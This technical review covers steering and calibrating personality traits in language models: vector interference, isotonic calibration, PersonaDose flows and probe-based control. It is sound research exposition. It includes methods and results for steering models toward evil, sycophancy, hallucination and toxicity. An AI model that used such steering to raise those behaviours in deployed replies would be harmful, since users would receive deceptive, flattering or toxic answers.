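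Traits that are correlated across people can still change separately. An adult can gain weight without getting taller, for example. Some of the Big Five personality traits are correlated too, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) mentions openness and extraversion as one such pair. A developer who wants to simulate realistic people might want these two to change together, whereas one who is building an assistant probably wants to control them separately.

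### Side effects of perpendicular vectors

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the effect of making Big Five vectors perpendicular. They made the vectors from conversations labelled high or low in each trait, then adjusted all five together until the cosine between any two was below 10⁻⁸. They steered Llama 3 8B towards and away from each trait with equal strength as it answered interview-style questions from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each column shows the effect of one vector, as the score when steering towards the trait minus the score when steering away:

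| | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness score | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness score | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion score | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness score | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism score | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

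The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. For the other vectors, the largest side effect was 83% to 96% of the intended effect. The original vectors, which did overlap, had side effects of similar size. For openness, the intended effect was 3.1 and the largest side effect was −3.5, where the largest possible difference is 4.

Most of the table fits a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, with neuroticism on the unpleasant side and the other traits on the pleasant side. Bhandari and colleagues similarly describe the changes as movement along a broader social axis. In Ministral 8B, the perpendicular neuroticism vector barely changed neuroticism (−0.13) but lowered extraversion by 1.13.

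Making the vectors perpendicular also made the text less fluent. On a 1-to-5 scale, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering Llama towards openness, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it. Another procedure, which adjusts the vectors one at a time, produced a conscientiousness vector that *lowered* conscientiousness by 3.00 points. At least one vector was exactly reversed, so the cause may be a sign flip in the calculation.

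A developer could try to cancel the side effects by combining vectors. One unit of a vector here is the whole change from steering away from its trait to steering towards it. If J were constant, 0.34 units of the openness vector would raise openness by 1 point, but would also raise extraversion by about 1 point. Raising openness by 1 point without changing extraversion would take 0.98 units of the openness vector and −0.98 of the extraversion vector, and would also raise conscientiousness by 2.2 points. Raising openness by 1 point without changing any of the other four traits would take 0.74 units of the neuroticism vector, the largest component, along with 0.35 of openness, 0.41 of conscientiousness, 0.18 of extraversion and 0.03 of agreeableness.

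Relying on these settings would be unwise. The openness values are all multiples of 1/10, and the extraversion values are all multiples of 1/8 after rounding, which suggests that each value averages only eight to ten answers. The slopes are also unlikely to stay constant over such large changes. Finally, the steering method, from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, projects the vectors onto a shared subspace before adding them. If that subspace had fewer than five dimensions, the five projected vectors couldn't all have been perpendicular.

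### Adding vectors that overlap

Feng and colleagues report nearly the opposite result. They made ten vectors for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait, using the persona-vector method. They call the vectors approximately orthogonal, but some overlap a lot. The cosine between "calm" and "dependable" is 0.75, an angle of 41°. Yet when they added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", with a coefficient of 1 each, the effects combined almost perfectly:

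| Vectors | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, if the effects add up | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, as measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.60, but at a coefficient of 2 the nervous vector raised carelessness by only 15.4 points, compared with 83.8 for nervousness. The vectors in the previous study had very large side effects even though they were perpendicular, so a cosine is evidently a poor substitute for measuring J.

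In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at a coefficient of 1 and raised the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, and extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. They conclude that the two controls are causally independent, but both scores started so high that neither had much room to rise. A test that started with both traits near 50 would be more convincing.

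They also built a system in which the model chooses new coefficients for the vectors before each reply in a conversation and adds the weighted vectors together. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time. This shows that sums of vectors can be useful in conversation, but not that each trait reached a chosen level.

### Making each vector after the last

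Steering vectors made separately can interfere with each other because each one comes from an unsteered model. If an extraversion vector changes the activations at one layer, a neuroticism vector at a later layer acts on activations different from those used to make it.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* proposes *Sequential Adaptive Steering* to fix this. The method trains a linear classifier to tell whether activations come from text high or low in the first trait, and uses the classifier's weights as the steering vector. It then trains a classifier for the next trait on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted along the first vector by random amounts. Because the random shifts are unrelated to the new trait, the classifier learns to ignore them. Each later classifier is trained with shifts from all the earlier vectors.

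The study tested this on Llama 3 8B with a profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, scored from 1 to 5:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independently made vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential vectors | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential vectors, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

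Independently made vectors nearly tripled perplexity but barely changed the traits. The sequential vectors moved all three traits in the intended direction but raised perplexity by 46%, just under the study's limit of 50%. Most of the benefit disappeared with randomly chosen layers, so choosing good layers seems to matter as much as training the vectors in sequence.

Sequential training also reduced the cosines between the vectors, and the paper attributes the improvement to this. Since perpendicular vectors didn't prevent side effects in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, training on shifted activations may matter more. The evidence covers only one three-trait profile, and the scores come from short sentences in which the model describes itself. A steady rise in one trait while the others stay fixed would be stronger evidence of separate control.

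### One vector for a combination

A developer can also extract a single vector for the whole combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, including introverted thinking (checking the logic of ideas) and extraverted intuition (coming up with possibilities). Jung's theory is controversial among psychologists, and the paper uses the tendencies only as convenient labels.

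They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, then had the models they wanted to steer play each character and fill in a questionnaire. To get a vector for two tendencies together, they added each character's two scores and subtracted the mean activations of the ten lowest-scoring characters from those of the ten highest. They then asked how much of this joint vector, v₁₂, they could rebuild from the two single vectors, by choosing w₁ and w₂ to minimise the length of

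v₁₂ − w₁v₁ − w₂v₂.

With the joint vector v₁₂ scaled to length one, the part left over after rebuilding it from the two single vectors had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. A leftover of 0.38 means that the two single vectors account for about 86% of the joint vector's squared length (1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86). Rebuilding the joint vector from two unrelated tendencies left averages of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38.

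Zai and colleagues interpret the leftover as a part of the combination that the single vectors miss. Some of it could be noise, since each vector depends on only twenty characters. A small leftover doesn't guarantee a balanced combination. In Gemma, the best fit for introverted feeling plus extraverted thinking had weights of 0.02 and 1.02, so the joint vector was almost entirely the extraverted thinking vector.

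They steered with a joint vector for only one combination, introverted thinking with extraverted intuition in Llama, and both questionnaire scores changed. They didn't compare it with the rebuilt vector, so it is unclear whether the leftover part affects the text. A joint vector also has only one coefficient, so a developer can't use it to raise one trait while holding the other fixed.

### Two levels in one prompt

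Traits can also interfere when they are set by prompting. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted models to show one or two qualities at levels from 0 to 4. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and assertiveness with formality, partly because research on people treats the qualities in each pair as distinct.

The models wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 examples of each. For each example, GPT-4.1 compared the replies at the five levels two at a time, in both orders, and picked the one with more of the quality. Labroo and colleagues ranked the replies by these choices and calculated Spearman's correlation with the requested order. These are the average correlations for humour in descriptions of structured data:

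| Model | Humour alone | Persuasiveness fixed | Persuasiveness random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

In the middle column, all five replies being ranked had the same requested level of persuasiveness, so changes in that request can't have affected their order. Llama's correlation still fell from 0.73 to 0.31. In terms of the response matrix, the humour control's effect on humour itself became weaker or less consistent once the prompt also mentioned persuasiveness. Varying the persuasiveness request lowered the correlation further, to 0.17, but with 75 examples and a standard deviation of about 0.5, this second drop could partly be chance.

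Clarity was harder to control than the other qualities. Gemma's correlation for clarity in stories fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the prompt also gave a random level of politeness, so Llama wasn't the only model with large losses. In arguments, Llama had no control over clarity even when it was the only request (correlation −0.02).

These correlations reflect only order, so even in Qwen the gaps between levels could have shrunk.

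### Why addition works in some studies and fails in others

Zeng and colleagues tested far more combinations than the other studies covered here, steering Qwen3 8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, with both vectors at a coefficient of 2.5. They counted a pair as *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither scored more than 20 points below its level when steered alone. In a *destructive* pair, both scores fell by more than 20 points, and in a *dominant* pair, one trait persisted and suppressed the other. Sixty-four pairs were constructive, 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive.

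Strength is one obvious difference from Feng and colleagues' successful addition. Both studies used persona vectors at layer 20 of a Qwen model of similar size, but Feng and colleagues added their vectors at a coefficient of 1. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each at 2.5, have the combined strength of one vector at about 3.5, and the total is higher if the vectors point in similar directions. Zeng and colleagues tested single traits only up to 2.5, so some destructive pairs may fail because the total steering is too strong rather than because the traits conflict. Replacing one of the two trait vectors with a random vector of the same length would help to distinguish these explanations.

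*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also suggests that strength matters, since simply adding the vectors worked reliably when each had a suitable layer and coefficient. According to the personality-slider study, the safe coefficient for each trait falls as more traits are active. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* notes that adding vectors at several layers can compound the loss of coherence.

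The studies also combined different kinds of traits. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* combined the language of a reply, its conciseness and an attribute related to refusal. A reply can easily be both short and in French. Zeng and colleagues' traits include optimistic and somber, and angry and agreeable, and a single reply can hardly show both traits in either pair at full strength. All 40 destructive pairs joined two traits that the model doesn't show strongly by default, perhaps because a trait that it does show by default can score highly without steering.

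How researchers make the vectors may also matter. Feng and colleagues compared replies to the same questions, while Bhandari and colleagues used labelled conversations. Open speakers in those conversations may also be more cheerful and talkative, so the resulting openness vector could include cheerfulness and talkativeness.

Researchers also define success differently. Bhandari and colleagues measured every side effect among five traits, whereas Feng and colleagues' controlled tests covered only a few of the possible side effects among their ten vectors. Zeng and colleagues scored only the two traits they were steering, and a pair could lose 20 points on each trait and still count as constructive. *ORBIT* (2026), which rotates activations instead of summing vectors, reports the fraction of targeted attributes that improve. By that measure, raising agreeableness by 2 points and caution by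 30 is a complete success, even if the developer asked for 15 points on each.

Most successful combinations also involve only two or three traits. Summed personality adapters roughly add their effects, but Bhandari, Fay and colleagues describe an earlier method of merging trained weights that loses control when all five Big Five traits are combined. Going from two controls to five increases the number of pairwise interactions that can go wrong from one to ten.

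## Calibrating the control against measured behaviour

Relabelling can calibrate any control whose mean score keeps rising as the setting increases, even if the response curve isn't straight. A developer who wants an agreeableness score of 60 can measure the curve and choose the setting that produces that score on average. FATE-5 is meant to teach the model the scale during training, whereas relabelling leaves the control unchanged and adds the scale afterwards. Zhou and colleagues used a coarse version of relabelling when they chose a phrase for each of ten intensity levels.

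### Measure, fit, invert and test

Suppose the developer scores replies at five steering coefficients and gets these means:

| Coefficient | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean | 5 | 22 | 18 | 60 | 85 |
| Fitted mean | 5 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 85 |

The measured mean falls from 22 at a coefficient of 0.5 to 18 at 1, so the line joining the points crosses 20 three times, at coefficients of about 0.44, 0.75 and 1.02. *Isotonic regression* removes the dip by finding the sequence that never falls and is closest to the measured means in squared distance. The usual algorithm goes through the means from left to right. When one is lower than its predecessor, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and if that average is lower than the mean before it, it includes that mean in the average too. Here 22 and 18 both become 20.

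The developer then joins the fitted points with straight lines and uses the curve to find the coefficient for each requested level. A request for 40 is halfway between 20 (at a coefficient of 1) and 60 (at 1.5), so it maps to 1.25. A request for 20 matches every coefficient from 0.5 to 1, and the developer can take the smallest, 0.5. Levels below 5 or above 85 are unreachable.

The last step is to generate replies at the chosen coefficients on questions left out of the fit. If a coefficient of 1.25 gives a mean of 46 on the new questions, the error for that request is 6 points.

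The procedure also works for trained labels, including those whose response curves noisy ratings have flattened.

### When the fit hides a reversal

Isotonic regression assumes that the true curve never falls. If each measured mean has a standard error of 4 points, a drop from 22 to 18 could easily be noise, and averaging the two is sensible. But the algorithm also averages real reversals. If the means were 5, 50, 10, 60 and 85, it would replace both 50 and 10 with 30. A request for 30 would then map to a coefficient of 0.5, where the measured mean was 50.

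The fit works less well for curves that rise and then collapse. Suppose the means are 5, 40, 80, 50 and 20 because the text becomes incoherent at high coefficients. The fitted values are then 5, 40, 50, 50 and 50. A request for 50 maps to a coefficient of 1, which produces 80, and a request for 70 counts as unreachable even though some coefficient between 0.5 and 1 would probably produce it. If the developer fits only the first three points, a request for 50 maps to 0.625 and a request for 70 maps to 0.875.

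Before using the fitted curve, a developer should compare it with the raw means. If they differ by more than the sampling error, the developer should collect more data or restrict the range of settings, because a smooth fitted curve is no evidence that the control is monotone.

### A learned flow in place of a fixed vector

*Persona Dosing* applies this procedure to a new kind of control. Jin and colleagues replace the fixed steering vector with PersonaDose, a small network that computes a different push for each activation. The network takes the current activation h, a time t and a written description c of the trait, and outputs a velocity v(h, t, c). The activation then moves according to

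dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

from time 0 to time T. The *flow time* T is the control setting. In practice, the software takes three steps, each adding T/3 times the velocity at the current point.

If the velocity were the same everywhere, this would be ordinary steering with a coefficient of T. A velocity that depends on h can decrease as the activation approaches its target. In an invented example, the activation is a single number that starts at 4, and its velocity is 10 − h. With T = 1.5, the three steps take it to 7, 8.5 and 9.25. A fixed vector with the same initial velocity of 6 would take it past 10 to 13.

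One network per model handles all seven traits in the study: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic. For each trait, the training data contain 150 replies that scored at least 50. Training draws the flow time T at random between 0.5 and 2 but uses the same target reply whatever T is, so only calibration links flow times to trait levels. Calibration later selected 56 flow times, 30 of which lie outside the training range.

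PersonaDose can reach higher trait scores than a difference-of-means vector while mean coherence stays at 75 or above. Averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, its highest scores were 75.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 82.3 in Qwen3 8B and 86.0 in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 41.9, 64.0 and 68.2 for the vector. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came from evil. The vector scored slightly higher than PersonaDose for sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen.

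### How close the requests came

Jin and colleagues measured each response curve at 13 flow times from 0 to 3, using ten questions per trait. They then requested levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait and tested the selected flow times on ten other questions, with ten replies to each. These are the results for sycophancy, with the flow time in brackets:

| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
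|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.3 (0.21) | 12.9 (0.40) | unreachable |
| 40 | 27.6 (0.38) | 37.1 (1.11) | 33.0 (0.30) |
| 60 | 65.4 (0.54) | 56.3 (1.49) | 58.0 (0.85) |
| 80 | 80.8 (0.74) | 80.5 (2.20) | 82.9 (1.27) |

The flow time for the same request differs between models by a factor of up to nearly four, but the scores for requests of 60 and 80 are similar. The mean error across all seven traits was 6.1 points in Llama, 6.2 in Qwen and 4.7 in Gemma. In all 36 comparisons between neighbouring reachable levels of the same trait, the higher request produced a higher mean score on the new questions, which is good evidence that control is monotone at these levels.

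The errors cover only the reachable requests, which were 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Gemma has the lowest error but could meet only half of the requests. Each model could reach only one of the four levels of optimism. Gemma could reach none of the levels of hallucination, most likely because it already scored above 80 without steering and the flow times were never negative.

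Some errors were much larger than the average. Of the 56 reachable requests, 12 produced scores more than 10 points off target. A request for a hallucination score of 80 in Qwen produced 61.3, and a request for 20 in Llama produced 38.3.

In Llama, four of the six reachable requests for 20 produced only 9 to 11. The measurements may have been too far apart. Where a response curve bends upwards, it lies below the straight line between two measured points, so a setting read off that line is too low. Measuring more flow times on the steep part of the curve would help.

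The small number of questions probably matters too. If the mean score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, two random sets of ten questions would differ by about 7 points on average at the same setting, and even a perfectly fitted curve would miss by about that much. With 100 questions in each set, the difference would be about 2 points.

### Keeping the text coherent

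The fitted curve covers only the trait score, so a reachable request can still produce poor text. In Llama, a request for a humour score of 80 produced 79.3, but mean coherence was only 68.4. Mean coherence fell below the limit of 75 for three of Llama's 22 reachable requests and one of Gemma's 14.

A limit met on the calibration questions may not hold on new ones. When Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that met the limit on the first ten questions, that setting also met it on the other ten for one of the three main traits in Llama, two in Qwen and all three in Gemma. Choosing the strongest permitted setting favours those that passed narrowly or by luck. A developer who needs a coherence of 75 could require 80 during calibration.

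### Calibrating an ordinary steering vector

The same procedure can calibrate a difference-of-means vector, which requires no training of an extra network. Jin and colleagues compared the two on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, using a version of the Qwen controller that they had trained further:

| | Calibrated vector | PersonaDose |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable requests | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Reachable with coherence of at least 75 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
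| Mean error over reachable requests | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Mean coherence | 76.5 | 86.3 |

The two errors are averages over different requests, so they don't show that PersonaDose is more accurate. A fairer test used only the 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, and three other judge models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) scored the replies. There was no clear difference in accuracy on any judge's scores, but all three rated PersonaDose's replies 12 to 16 points higher for coherence.

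Calibration therefore seems to work about as well for a plain vector as for the learned flow, at the levels the vector can reach. The flow mainly adds coherence and, for traits like evil, a wider range. A developer who only wants sycophancy levels up to 80 in Qwen may not need the flow.

### Measuring again after a change

A calibration applies only to the version of the control it was measured on. When Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the flow time for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They didn't test the old setting on the new controller, but the new controller scored 80.6 at a flow time of 1.18 and 95.6 at 2. A user who asked for 60 using the old calibration would therefore probably get a score between those two.

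After recalibration, the same request produced 60.4. Recalibrating took 390 replies per trait, with three replies to each of ten questions at each of 13 flow times. This takes little compute compared with training, so a developer can repeat it whenever the model or the controller changes. A new system prompt, sampling temperature or judge could also shift the curve.

### Calibrating reasoning effort

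Calibration can also make a trained label easier to use. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) trained models to adjust how much they reason before answering a maths problem. The prompt ends with a sentence such as "Let's spend 60% effort." During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a correct answer earns a reward only if its length is below the stated fraction of a reference length. The reference is 2.5 times the average length of the correct attempts, so if those average 1,000 tokens, the limit at 60% effort is 1,500 tokens.

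This teaches the model to write less at lower effort, but not to write exactly 60% as much at 60% effort. To match effort to length, Kleinman and colleagues took 45 problems from three maths datasets and measured the length at each effort label as a share of the length at 100%. They averaged the shares for each label and used the averages to choose a label for each requested length. If a label of 50% gave 35% of the full length, for example, a user who asked for 35% would get the label of 50%. On new problems, the share of the full length differed from the requested share by 11% on average.

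They also calibrated the label against accuracy, again as a share of the full-effort value, with an average error of 4%. A user can't set length and accuracy independently, because one label controls both. If a label of 50% gives 35% of the length and 80% of the accuracy, a user can ask for either figure but can't get 35% of the length with 90% of the accuracy.

Measuring length relative to the same problem at full effort helps a single map work for both easy and hard problems, whose absolute response lengths differ a lot. Calibration can't help if the label has no effect on how much the model writes, as happened in a comparison run with only a small fixed penalty on length.

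### Aiming at a score while writing

All these calibrated controls choose a setting before the reply begins and don't check the reply as the model writes it. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Pre-Control, which predicts the final score during generation and corrects the activations whenever the prediction is off target.

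A small network V reads the model's activation h after each token and predicts the score that the finished response will get. To train it, they have a reward model score complete responses, and they train each prediction towards a blend of later predictions and the final score. During generation, the software repeatedly applies

h ← h − α∇(V(h) − τ)²,

where τ is the requested score on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the step size. If V predicts 0.8 and the request is 0.6, each step moves the activation in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest. At 0.6 the gradient is zero and the correction stops. Ordinary steering has no such stopping point.

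Pre-Control aims at each answer rather than the mean. Its stated goal is to minimise the expected squared distance between the score and the request, which splits into two parts:

E[(score − τ)²] = (mean score − τ)² + variance.

If the requested score is 60 on a 100-point scale, the squared error is 1,600 when half the replies score 20 and half score 100, but only 25 when they all score 55. A method that reduced the squared error would therefore also reduce the spread that calibration does not account for.

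The developer requests five scores at once, such as 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity. In the main tests on two small models, Pre-Control had modest success, turning 6.6% to 30.7% of the responses that had missed the request into exact matches on all five scores. This test is strict because, if the five matches were independent, a model that got each score right 58% of the time would match all five only 6.6% of the time.

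But the results on general conversation aren't much better by a more forgiving measure, the total distance from the five requested scores. For that request, the distance in Llama 3.2 3B was 2.19 without control and 2.16 with Pre-Control. Pre-Control's success rate was 8.0%, compared with 5.4% for stating the scores in the prompt, a difference of at most about 13 of the 519 test prompts. Pre-Control did better on programming tasks, where it reduced the distance for one request from 2.95 to 1.95.

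The method doesn't guarantee that a response will hit its target. It relies on V to predict the reward model's score, and on the reward model to measure the right thing. If the target is 0.6 and V predicts 0.6 for a response that will actually score 0.4, the software won't correct it. The same reward model supplied the training scores and evaluated the results, so the tests wouldn't reveal errors in its scoring.

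### A guarantee about activations

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) offer a mathematical guarantee in *LiSeCo*, first released as *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict the probability that the text has some attribute, such as toxicity. The developer sets an allowed range for this probability. At each token, the software leaves the activation alone if the prediction is within the range, and otherwise adds the shortest vector that brings the prediction to the nearest edge.

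For a probe with weights w and an upper limit of p, that vector is

θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w · x) w/|w|²,

where x is the activation. Suppose w = (2, 1) and x = (1, 0). Then w · x = 2, which the probe converts to a probability of 88%. With a limit of 50%, the log-odds have to fall to 0, so θ = (−2/5)(2, 1) = (−0.8, −0.4). The new activation is (0.2, −0.4), and the probe now gives it exactly 50%.

This guarantee covers every controlled activation in every answer, so it is much stronger than a statement about the mean. But it applies only to the probe's prediction. It would extend to the text only if the probe matched the final attribute score for every activation the model could have, including those that steering creates. Cheng and Amo Alonso say this assumption rarely holds in practice. On ordinary text, their probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

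In tests on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the activations stayed within the requested ranges. The share of toxic or negative texts rose with the setting but didn't equal it, and even the extreme settings didn't produce 0% or 100%. Since the relationship was monotone, a developer could calibrate the setting with the same measure-and-invert procedure, within the range the method can reach.

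The probe can also fail on unfamiliar text. When the method steered Gemma from English to Spanish, a language classifier put the average probability that the output was Spanish at 91% on familiar kinds of text, 61% on parliamentary proceedings and 29% on computer code. For Llama, the figure on code was still 89%. A calibration measured on everyday conversation could therefore be badly wrong for a user who asks about code, even if every activation passes the probe's test.

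### A scale with a fixed end point

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, try to make the strength setting mean the same thing in different models. For each neuron, they compare its activations on ordinary text with its activations on text that shows a concept, and fit a straight-line map T(a) = ωa + β that turns the first distribution into the second. The strength λ then blends the original and mapped activations:

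(1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 the activation doesn't change, and at λ = 1 it moves to its mapped value. Suppose a neuron's activations average 1 with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary text, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 on the target text. An activation of 5 is two standard deviations above the ordinary average, so the map sends it to 6, which is two standard deviations above the target average. With λ = 0.5, it moves halfway, to 5.5. Ordinary steering would add 3, the difference between the averages, and send it to 8, which is four standard deviations above the target average.

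In Gemma 2 2B, seven concepts appeared most often close to λ = 1, where a judge found the concept in a median of 87% of texts. At higher values, the text got worse and the concepts appeared less often. A version that only shifted the mean peaked at about 2.5. Full transport (λ = 1) was also the best setting for reducing toxicity and increasing truthfulness in both models Rodríguez and colleagues tested. This removes much of the need to search for a suitable coefficient.

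The method doesn't turn λ into a trait score, however. Moving the activations 60% of the way may not move agreeableness 60% of the way, and the end point depends on the examples. If the target texts are only mildly agreeable, full transport makes the model mildly agreeable. Even with perfect maps, the method would only match each neuron's distribution over many texts, which doesn't guarantee the trait level of any one answer. It also treats neurons as independent, although they often vary together. A developer who wants a trait score of 60 still has to measure the mean score at several values of λ.

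### Adjusting the strength for each token

Another way to deal with differences between prompts is to steer only where it's needed. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to any existing steering method. A classifier at each layer estimates the probability g that a token's activation comes from unwanted text, such as toxic text. The software then replaces the activation h with

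(1 − g)h + gT(h),

where T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. A harmless token with g = 0.05 gets 5% of the change, and a toxic one with g = 0.9 gets 90%.

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a difference-of-means vector reduced the toxicity of replies to provocative prompts from 25.5% to 13.7%. Adding the gate reduced toxicity further, to 8.6%, and left perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on general knowledge questions about the same as with the vector alone. In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the model continued a fairy-tale opening with a passage about programming when the vector was ungated. With the gated vector, it continued the fairy tale, even at twice the overall strength.

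The gate sets how much to steer, but it doesn't take a requested trait level as input, so it can't by itself produce a level of 60 rather than 40. It also depends on the classifier, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained on only 32 unwanted and 32 neutral sentences in the toxicity test. A developer could calibrate the overall strength of a gated method, but the curve relating strength to the average trait level would depend on the mix of prompts. If half the calibration prompts trigger the gate but only a tenth of users' prompts do, the same strength will change the average much less in use.

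### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration corrects for a nonlinear relationship between the control setting and the measured behaviour. It also corrects for differences in scale between models, as long as the developer measures each model. Several other failures remain even when the calibration curve fits the measurements perfectly.

Calibration can't create levels that the control doesn't reach. The controller couldn't bring Llama to an evil score of 80 even after further training, and relabelling the existing flow times wouldn't change that. The developer needs a different control, or negative settings if the unreachable level is below the unsteered one. Calibration can deal with incoherent text only by ruling out the settings that produce it, which shrinks the usable range.

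Calibration can't ensure that each answer matches the requested strength. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks Llama whether smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. When the requested sycophancy was 20, 40, 60 and 80, single replies scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3. The reply at 40 was 43 points too high, even though the mean score at that setting was 38.1 over all the test questions.

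On prompts where steering works backwards, the calibrated setting lowers the trait while the average across prompts stays on target. The developer has to check scores for individual prompts to find these cases. When a prompt's replies vary around the target score of 60, it would help to generate several and keep the closest one. This doesn't work if the model can't produce a reply that scores 60 for that prompt.

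Traits can interfere with each other, so the map for agreeableness is also valid only at the caution setting where the developer measured it.

Any fault in the trait score carries over to the calibration, such as a judge's bias towards long replies or a questionnaire's weak link to behaviour. Testing the calibration on new questions won't expose these faults if the answers are scored in the same way. To find them, the developer would need human ratings or a test of behaviour, such as whether the model drops a correct answer when a user objects.
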